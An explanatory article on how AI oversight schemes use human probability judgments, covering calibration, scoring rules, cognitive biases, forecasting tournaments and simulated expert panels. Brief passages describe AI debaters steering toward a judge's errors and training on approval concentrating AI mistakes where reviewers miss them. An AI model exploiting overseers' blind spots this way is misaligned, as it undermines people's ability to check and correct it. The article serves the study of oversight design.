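# Oversight schemes that rely on human probability judgments: how errors enter, how they spread, and which designs tolerate them

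## Where oversight schemes ask people for probabilities

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people judge what an AI system does or could do, and those judgments guide actions such as rewarding an answer during training, approving a release, or stopping a project. Several forms of oversight require the judgment to be a probability. For example, a biosecurity expert estimates the chance that a new model helps someone build a weapon, or a judge who has heard two AI systems argue says she is 70% sure the first is right. A calculation then turns the probability into a decision. The quality of that decision depends on how accurate the probability is and how the calculation handles errors in it.

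### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is easy to interpret because there are many similar days. There is no such set of similar cases for a 2% chance that a particular model, once released, contributes to a catastrophe. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that if a probability is only a frequency, a coin that lands only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that a single person's probability of death "has no meaning at all".

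Oversight schemes need the other main interpretation of probability, as a *credence*, which measures how strongly a given person believes a claim. The traditional way to define a credence is with a bet. Your credence in an event is 2% if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. (Strictly, the payoffs should be in units of utility, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire.) *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also treats experts' numbers as degrees of belief, open to revision as evidence arrives.

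Logic alone puts only weak limits on credences. Suppose someone gives 30% to each of two events that cannot both happen, and 50% to the claim that one or the other will. Using tickets that pay $1 if they win, a bettor can sell her one on each event for 30 cents apiece, buy one from her on the combined claim for 50 cents, and keep 10 cents whatever happens. Credences that obey the laws of probability are *coherent*, and can't be exploited this way. But a person can be coherent and still almost certain of something ridiculous, so we also want a way to compare credences with the world.

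### Calibration, discrimination and scores

*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated probabilities match frequencies. If the match is perfect, 80% of the claims to which the person gives 80% turn out true. Calibration can be measured across a set of judgments even when each claim comes up only once. *Discrimination* is how well a person's probabilities separate the claims that turn out true from those that turn out false. A person can have one without the other. If half of all claims are true, someone who says 50% every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Someone who says 60% for every true claim and 40% for every false one is miscalibrated but discriminates perfectly, and is more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mention that some authors reject calibration as a standard for this reason.

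*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting a person to state a judgment, here a probability, and it often includes a score. The obvious score, proportional to the probability a judge gave to the right answer, rewards exaggeration. If her credence is 70%, she expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment or score on which a person does best, on average, by reporting her true credence; it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known one is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. With a credence of 70%, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a report of 100% has 0.30. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Glenn Brier remarked when he proposed the score that nobody could "game"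 it.

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the person gave to the actual outcome, so it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The two scores treat confident mistakes very differently. For example, three people judge the same ten claims, five of which are true. Ana gives every claim 50%. Ben gives 80% to five claims, four of them true, and 20% to the other five, one of them true. Cleo sorts the claims as Ben does but gives them 99% and 1%.

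| | Stated probabilities | Brier score | Mean logarithmic score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% throughout | 0.250 | −1.00 |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 0.160 | −0.72 |
| Cleo | 99% and 1% | 0.196 | −1.34 |

Ben scores best under both rules. Cleo beats Ana on the Brier score because her sorting improves her score more than her overconfidence worsens it. She comes last on the logarithmic score because each of her two misses carries a 6.6-point penalty. Choosing between the rules in effect means choosing how heavily to penalize a confident miss.

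The Brier score splits into parts that show where a person's trouble lies. Group the judgments by stated probability. Let w be the share of judgments in a group, p the probability stated there, q the fraction of the group that turned out true, and ȳ the fraction true overall. Then, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives,

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term measures miscalibration, the second measures discrimination, and the third measures how uncertain the questions were. For Cleo the sum is 0.036 − 0.090 + 0.250. Ben's first term is zero, and the other two are the same as Cleo's. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives the general form, which holds for any proper scoring rule. It also sums the squared gaps over every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so interpreting a published figure requires knowing which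 convention it follows.

The *log odds* of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are zero at 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. Evidence adds up on this scale. If an assessor starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her log odds rise by 2.3, which takes her to about 9%. The scale also spreads out small probabilities, which much of AI risk assessment deals with. Going from 1% to 0.1% is about 64 times as large a step in log odds as going from 50.9% to 50%, though both are drops of 0.9 percentage points.

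### Noise, shared bias and targeted error

*Noise* is error that varies unpredictably between people or occasions and tends to average out. *Shared bias* is error in the same direction across people or questions, which averaging does not remove. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of some harm, and each expert's estimate is typically off by 1.0 in log odds. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 estimates will typically be off by only 0.2, which gives a probability of about 1.6% to 2.4%. If all the experts instead lean 1.0 too low, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same few papers, their average will be about 0.75%, and adding 2,500 more experts with the same bias will not correct it.

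Raters may share several biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, identify automation bias (assuming that a machine's output is correct) and confirmation bias (favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs) as threats to people who check AI answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that a recent, well-publicised failure can lead an expert to overrate the chance of another. Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on the scheme's design as well as on the person, because one rater's quirk is noise in a panel of fifty but bias if the scheme relies on that rater alone.

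A *targeted error* is one that matters because a person or a training process steers toward questions the human gets wrong. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of questions. If she receives questions at random, 1% of her answers will be wrong, which many schemes could tolerate. But suppose a debater can choose which of 100 questions decides the argument. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that she gets at least one of the 100 wrong, and a skilled enough debater will find it.

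Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI is not trying to deceive them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that sampling the human's answers often enough deals with noise, but that dealing with systematic error requires asking different questions.

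### The schemes

**Preference elicitation.** In a standard gamble, a person compares a certain outcome with a lottery between a better outcome and a worse one. She then states the chance of the better outcome at which she would be indifferent between the lottery and the certain outcome. If the worse outcome has a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1, that chance is her utility for the certain outcome. Raters who train AI systems usually say only which output is better, but AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* considers having them also say how confident they are, so that more confident judgments count for more.

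A **risk threshold** is a level of risk, stated as a probability or expected harm, above which a developer must act or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the example of US aviation, where the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies have mostly preferred *capability thresholds*, which are levels of measured ability that trigger safeguards without a stated probability of harm.

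Comparing an AI system against a risk threshold requires an estimate of the risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a scenario such as a ransomware attack into steps, have experts estimate each one, and simulate the whole chain many times to reach claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". The experts use a modified *Delphi method*, in which a panel makes repeated anonymous estimates and gets feedback on the others' answers between rounds. In one model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), with ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert must give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason.

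**Confidence in safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assessors give a probability to each component of the argument, and a formula combines these into confidence in the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this confidence from any probability within the claim itself. It gives the analogy of a weather forecaster who can put 95% confidence in her next forecast of a sunny day if one in twenty such forecasts fails.

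**Debate judging.** In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of debate, with people as debaters in some conditions, in which the judge splits 100% between two answers and earns a logarithmic score. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gives to that debater's side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge is an AI that attaches a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00 to each verdict. Market making, a relative of debate, also works by changing a judge's credence.

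**Priors over hypotheses.** In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed asking people to judge how probable a set of background assumptions is, and how probable each known answer would be if the assumptions held. A search would then find the assumptions with the best combined score, and people would use them to answer new questions. Beth Barnes restated the idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, but thought it unreasonable to ask for these probabilities directly. Barnes suggested asking people which of two candidates is more likely and fitting a model to the comparisons.

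| Scheme | Who gives the number | What they answer | What the number produces | Does anyone learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference elicitation | The person whose preferences count, or a rater | "At what chance would you take the gamble?" or "How sure are you that this output is better?" | A utility, or a weight on a training signal | For a gamble, no: there is no outside fact to learn. For a rating, sometimes |
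| Risk thresholds | Domain experts, usually a panel | "How likely is this step of the attack to succeed?" | An estimated risk to set against the limit | Seldom for rare catastrophes; more often for common harms |
| Safety cases | Developers' assessors or outside reviewers | "How likely is this part of the argument to hold?" | Confidence that the system is safe enough | Only if the system visibly fails |
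| Debate judging | A judge who knows less than the debaters | "How likely is each answer to be right?" | A verdict, and the debaters' reward | In experiments, yes; in use, often not |
| Priors over hypotheses | Human labellers | "How plausible are these assumptions?" | The assumptions used for new questions | For the known answers, yes; for the prior and the new questions, no |

### Whether anyone learns the truth

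The last column determines whether anyone can check calibration, because computing a frequency or applying a scoring rule requires known outcomes.

The evidence available to experts can vary widely within a single scheme. Experts on cyberattacks can base their judgments on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological weapons have no comparable record and must reason about attacks that have not occurred. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks does set an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, since ruling out a risk above one in a thousand per release with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 comparable releases without an incident.

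The problem is worse for safety cases. The forecaster in the analogy can check her twenty sunny-day forecasts against the weather, and a wrong one does little harm. Bowkis and colleagues observe that an overoptimistic assessment of a powerful AI could lead to its deployment before anyone finds the mistake, so assessors cannot safely learn from their errors in the usual way. Debate seems less affected, because experimenters choose questions with known answers and can tell the judge after every session how she did. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system will not necessarily provide such feedback. A judge's good record on questions with known answers is also only indirect evidence of how she would do on the questions for which people would want a debate.

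Even without knowing the true answers, overseers can catch incoherence, and they can measure noise by asking several people the same question or one person twice. These checks miss shared bias, because a panel whose members all lean the same way looks like a panel that agrees. Targeted error is even harder to detect, because the check has to cover the questions that debaters or a training process actually produce. A reader of the AISI post asked how anyone could verify a judge's error rate on questions that have no answer key. One reply was to get better answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, and use those as the key. That works only if the extra effort brings people closer to the truth and someone knows which questions to spend it on.

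## How human probabilities go wrong, and by how much

Researchers usually study probability judgments by asking questions whose answers they already know. They ask people how likely it is that a general-knowledge claim is true, or that a cell in a photograph is cancerous, and compare the stated probabilities with the facts. The errors can be large, and they vary a good deal with the person and the wording of the question, so the error measured in one experiment is only a rough guide to the error in a different task.

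### Overconfidence and narrow ranges

The standard measure of overconfidence is a person's average confidence minus the share of her answers that are right. If she is 80% confident on average and gets 65% of the questions right, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the early experiments and found overconfidence on most general-knowledge tests, especially hard ones. Critics replied that the experimenters had chosen too many trick questions, such as whether Rome or New York is further south. Most people know that Rome is warmer and wrongly infer that it is further south.

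Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, designed a test to meet this objection. They gave 213 people from Uppsala, Sweden, questions chosen to be representative, with a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. People who were good with numbers were not overconfident on average, but less numerate people were.

Newcomers to a task can do much worse. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They classified about 70% of the images correctly, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when a typical participant answered 90%, the cell was cancerous only about two times in three. These results come from a phase in which participants learned the right answer after every image.

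People also give ranges that are too narrow, an error that the psychologist Don Moore calls *overprecision*. Ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time often contain it only about half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, such ranges would need to be 2.4 times as wide to reach 90%. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgment in safety engineering, reports that experts who go beyond their data give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. Risk models that simulate a chain of events from experts' ranges will have the same false precision.

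### Anchors, stories and categories

Anchoring means starting from a number that happens to be at hand and adjusting it too little. In Rae and Alexander's example, an expert estimates the hourly risk of death in a car and then on a motorbike. Her two answers will probably be closer together than the real figures. In the cyberattack model described earlier, experts estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, so they have 40 chances to anchor on their answer for the previous level. If they do, the model will understate how much risk a more capable AI adds.

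Adding detail to a scenario can make people judge it more likely when they should judge it less likely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman named Linda who fits the stereotype of a feminist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Almost 90% of people chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Winman and colleagues, representative questions do not seem to reduce this *conjunction error*, and it remains common even among highly numerate people. Part of the explanation is that people tend to average probabilities that they should multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining a dangerous virus and, if he does, a 60% chance of managing to release it. The chance of both is 3%, but the average of the two numbers is about 33%. Few experts would answer 33%, but even a modest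 shift toward it is a large error relative to 3%.

Splitting an event into parts also changes the probability people assign to it. In Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory*, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a support s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Spelling out what A includes tends to raise its support. If "a cyberattack" has a support of 1 and "no cyberattack" a support of 4, the judged probability of an attack is 20%. If "ransomware, an attack on the power grid or some other cyberattack" has a support of 1.5, the judged probability rises to 27%, though the event is the same.

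Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect, *partition dependence*, in which the probabilities people report depend on how a form divides the outcomes into categories. People seem to start by dividing the probability equally among the categories and then adjust too little. For example, an assessor whose own credence in a catastrophe is 2% might give answers that put 90% of the weight on her own credences and 10% on an equal split.

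| Categories on the form | Her total for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One for catastrophe, four for harmless outcomes | 3.8% |
| One for catastrophe, one for everything else | 6.8% |
| Four for types of catastrophe, one for everything else | 9.8% |

Fox and Clemen found a smaller effect among people who knew the subject better, but experts in decision analysis still showed it. The amount of detail a briefing gives about each possible cause has a similar influence. Rae and Alexander report that if a briefing describes operator error at length and mechanical failure briefly, experts' answers lean toward operator error, although the lack of detail should only make them less certain about mechanical failure.

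*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that these errors may come from people who follow the laws of probability but make random mistakes along the way. Suppose someone estimates a frequency by going through remembered cases and misreads 1% of them, in either direction. If the true frequency is 0.1%, she will mistake about 1% of the non-events for events and arrive at roughly 1.1%. In the paper's experiments, which included questions about Irish weather such as the chance that a day is "cold and windy", people's estimates came close to obeying the laws of probability specifically when combined in sums where random mistakes should cancel. If this account is right, random mistakes will give the members of a panel a shared bias on rare events, because near zero there is little room to err downward and everyone's estimate is pushed up.

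### Words for probabilities

If a scheme lets people say "unlikely" or "very unlikely" instead of giving a number, readers supply their own numbers. In 1951 colleagues of Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, agreed on a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* (2022) describes similar variation in Kent's survey of 23 intelligence officers. It also cites a study in which German accountants interpreted the probability phrases in international accounting standards as significantly lower values than American accountants did.

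The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers of the panel's sentences took the phrase to mean a probability well above 10%, even when the definitions were available. Readers interpreted the phrase more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to it.

Expressing a probability in words instead of numbers also loses information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs an early-warning project on mass killing, summarises research on geopolitical forecasts by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Sorting numerical forecasts into a few broad categories reduced accuracy for forecasters at every skill level, and most for the best forecasters. Numbers can be misread too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers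 think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters* estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Participants forecast in private, then debated in teams, with cash prizes for useful explanations.

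Experts and superforecasters ended far apart in their estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%.

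They disagreed most about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Over the tournament, AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two groups halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log odds, from 2.5 to 2.1.

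Noise would not produce such a gap between the medians of two sizeable groups, so at least one group must share a bias, and both have possible sources of one. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange scenarios. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI.

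More discussion did little to narrow the disagreement about AI. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people spent weeks discussing it. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Karger says the answer to the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, on average.

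Some of the tournament's shorter-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

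| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are only weak evidence that the experts are also right about extinction, because all four questions depend on how fast AI improves. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and each alone gives a ratio of only between 2 and 4 to 1. Across the 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the experts were further off on some climate technologies. For example, they expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide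 from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so we can't yet use the track record to choose between extinction estimates. But it suggests caution about low probabilities that AI will reach some ability by a given date, since people with very different views of the danger set such probabilities too low.

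### Very small probabilities

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the form of the question made far more difference than expertise did. The researchers asked several hundred people recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, for estimates in percentages. The medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. The researchers then gave the same people eight or ten reference probabilities for unlikely events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimates dropped by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

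The survey changed the format and added the references at the same time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader thought the format alone might explain the difference, because people mostly see percentages in questions such as who will win an election and "1 in X" in questions such as who will win the lottery. Another reader suspected the long list of tiny numbers, and a follow-up survey gives this some support. When the researchers removed the smallest reference probabilities, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger points out that these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer means "less than anything you mentioned", and a calculation that treats it as a measured credence will produce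 a meaningless result.

Each format may pull answers toward the numbers that people usually see in it, so the gap between formats doesn't show that the percentages were wrong and the tiny numbers right. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible may write 1% because she rarely uses a smaller percentage. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, and put it at about 15%.

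A reference probability can help when people know how the event compares with it. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that deadly stings are probably more common and moved to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer was about 1 in 50,000. She could make this comparison because she knew something about both stings and lightning. It is much harder to say whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than a death by lightning.

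Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then overrate its probability. A risk assessment could therefore overstate the probability of the scenarios it lists and implicitly assign zero to any that nobody thought to include.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected the format to matter less in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already formed a view of the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but as another reader replied, a smaller effect could still be large when the effect on the public is nearly six orders of magnitude. If the effect on AI experts were only a third as large on a logarithmic scale, it would still change their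 estimates by a factor of about 84 and turn 3% into roughly 1 in 2,800. As of September 2024 the institute had not run the comparison on experts or superforecasters. The experiment would be inexpensive, and its result would affect almost every published estimate of catastrophic risk from AI.

### A straight-line model of the errors

To follow errors through a calculation, we need a compact description of them. One common model treats the log odds that a person reports as a straight-line function of the true log odds. Write L(p) for the log odds of p. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* gives the model in the form

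L(reported) = γ × L(true) + (1 − γ) × L(p₀).

The slope γ is 1 when a person's reports are undistorted. A person with a slope below 1 overstates small probabilities and understates large ones, while a slope above 1 makes her answers too extreme. The fixed point p₀ is the one probability that she always reports correctly. For a one-time event, the "true" probability has to mean the one that the available evidence supports.

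If the slope is 0.6 and the fixed point is 50%, the second term is zero, so the person's log odds are 0.6 times the true log odds. A true probability of 0.1% has log odds of −6.91. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −4.14, the log odds of about 1.6%, so the person overstates the risk by a factor of about 16.

| True probability | Reported with slope 0.6 | Reported with slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.40% | 0.0001% |
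| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 21% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% | 96% |

The distortion does the most damage to small probabilities, and it shrinks the differences between risks. If a developer's safeguards cut a small risk by a factor of 100, an assessor with a slope of 0.6 will report a fall by a factor of only about 16. The size of the error also depends on the fixed point. With the same slope, a true 0.1% becomes 1.6% if the fixed point is 50%, but 0.65% if it is 10%.

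People often overstate small probabilities and understate large ones, which implies a slope below 1. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes one explanation. When people are unsure of their impression of a frequency, they lean more on a prior guess, which lowers the slope. If that is right, the slope should be especially low for unfamiliar risks. But the novices who judged blood cells made the opposite error and gave answers that were far too extreme.

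Published slopes are not always comparable, because many studies fit the line in the other direction, from the stated probability to the truth. In that direction, a slope below 1 means that the answers are too extreme, as with the novices' slope of about 0.28 in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits prediction-market prices the same way, so a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50% and traders overpay for longshots. If people reported without noise, one slope would be the reciprocal of the other, so a slope of 0.6 in one direction would be 1.67 in the other.

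Random errors can make a judge look overconfident even if her reports are right on average for any given true value. Suppose the true log odds across many questions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge adds random errors with the same standard deviation. The slope from truth to report is 1, because her errors average out at each true value. But a report of 2.0 comes, on average, from a true value of only 1.0, because the most extreme reports tend to include large errors. The slope from report to truth is therefore 0.5. Someone correcting a stated probability needs the slope of 0.5, while someone simulating what experts will say needs the slope of 1.

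The straight line is one of several shapes that researchers use. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) lists rival curves and derives the distortion from noise in how the brain encodes probabilities. Much of the evidence comes from choices between gambles and from tasks such as judging the share of coloured dots on a screen, and nobody has measured the slope for experts who estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A person's slope is probably not fixed. If the respondents in the public survey really believed in a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction, their answer of 5% would imply a slope of 0.18, far lower than the 0.6 in the example. The model is better suited to testing how a result would change if the slope were 0.6 or 1.5 than to correcting an individual expert's answer.

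### When expertise and feedback help

Weather forecasters show that people can learn to give good probabilities. When American forecasters announced a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. They make forecasts every day and see the outcome soon afterwards, and the atmosphere follows stable physical laws. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, agreed that these are the conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: regular patterns in the environment and long practice with prompt feedback.

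Rae and Alexander similarly think that safety experts deserve special weight on local, well-understood mechanisms, such as how a fire spreads or how much load a structure can bear. The advantage fades when it is unclear what belongs in the model. A climate scientist can estimate the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but her expertise helps much less in predicting how governments will respond. Familiarity with data does not always help much. In one study they cite, insurance underwriters, who regularly saw mortality figures, estimated mortality risks only slightly better than lay people did.

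Feedback does not always improve calibration. The novices in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* saw the right answer after each of 100 images, yet their probabilities remained far too extreme. The paper cites earlier findings that neither outcomes alone nor proper scoring rules improve calibration. Rae and Alexander do report gains from sample tasks with feedback on performance, so it may matter whether people learn only that they were wrong or also that they are wrong too often when they say 90%. In the blood-cell experiment, some novices practised with an AI that was highly accurate but expressed only moderate confidence, and their slope rose from about 0.29 to 0.55 in a later test without the AI. Novices who saw the same AI's predictions with well-calibrated, and therefore more extreme, probabilities did not improve.

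Most oversight questions are hard to learn from because their answers seldom become known. Small probabilities would be hard to check even with many known outcomes. If an expert gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 independent events, she should expect about one to happen. She has a 37% chance of seeing none if she is right, and a 14% chance if the real probability is twice what she said. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes training people on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where outcomes are plentiful. It is not known whether the skill would carry over to real catastrophes.

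The same difficulty affects ordinary engineering. Rae and Alexander note that standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low to demonstrate. An expert who says a system meets such a target is, in practice, endorsing its design and the process behind it, even if she expresses this as a probability.

AI adds two complications. The systems change quickly, so experience with last year's model may be a poor guide to the next one. Feedback is also uneven, because assessors can learn from a disaster they failed to predict but not from a false alarm. If an assessor gives a high probability of harm and the developer cancels the release, nobody finds out whether the assessor was right.

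## Asking for, scoring and combining the probabilities

Experts who rarely learn whether they were right have little chance to improve with practice, so an oversight scheme has to rely on its procedure for accuracy. Its designers choose who answers, how to word the questions, how the experts exchange views and what to do with their numbers. Several of these choices can double or halve the final probability, so designers should make them before the answers come in, when nobody knows which option would give the convenient result.

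### Choosing who answers

The people who know most about a danger are hard to recruit. For the ransomware model described earlier, SaferAI, an organisation that models AI risks, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*). For a pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited 20 people to a two-hour workshop, and seven answered every question (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). People who understand both the danger and AI are even rarer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts thought such people were necessary for meaningful estimates.

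Trained forecasters are easier to find than domain experts. A common hypothesis, which *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* finds plausible, is that calibration training improves calibration and domain expertise improves discrimination. If so, a panel needs both. But the evidence so far shows little difference in accuracy between the two groups. On the resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate.

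The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters, and the two groups also gave similar answers. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so adding forecasters to the panel did not remove the shared bias.

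### Language models as simulated experts

Language models can answer thousands of questions at little cost. A researcher gives the model several personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and treats their replies as those of a panel. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. The paper's risk model multiplies these factors together, and the experts' answers sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the personas' answers did.

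Both kinds of panel made elementary mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes said that a more capable AI would help attackers less. One human expert gave a figure a third as large as the no-AI baseline she was supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They gave each panel the success rates of various AI agents on cybersecurity tests, with one rate hidden, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average rate missed by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, the panels' estimates no longer tracked the true rates on two of the three tests, so the models were using what they knew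 about particular agents. That knowledge is only loosely related to what a risk model needs, and a panel that can tell which of two AI agents is stronger may know little about how many criminal groups will attack hospitals next year.

Agreement with human experts is also a weak standard when the humans disagree. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot workshop with simulated panels. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human group by 5 percentage points on average, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. In a repeat of a study of melting ice sheets, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres for the contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, compared with the human median of 120.

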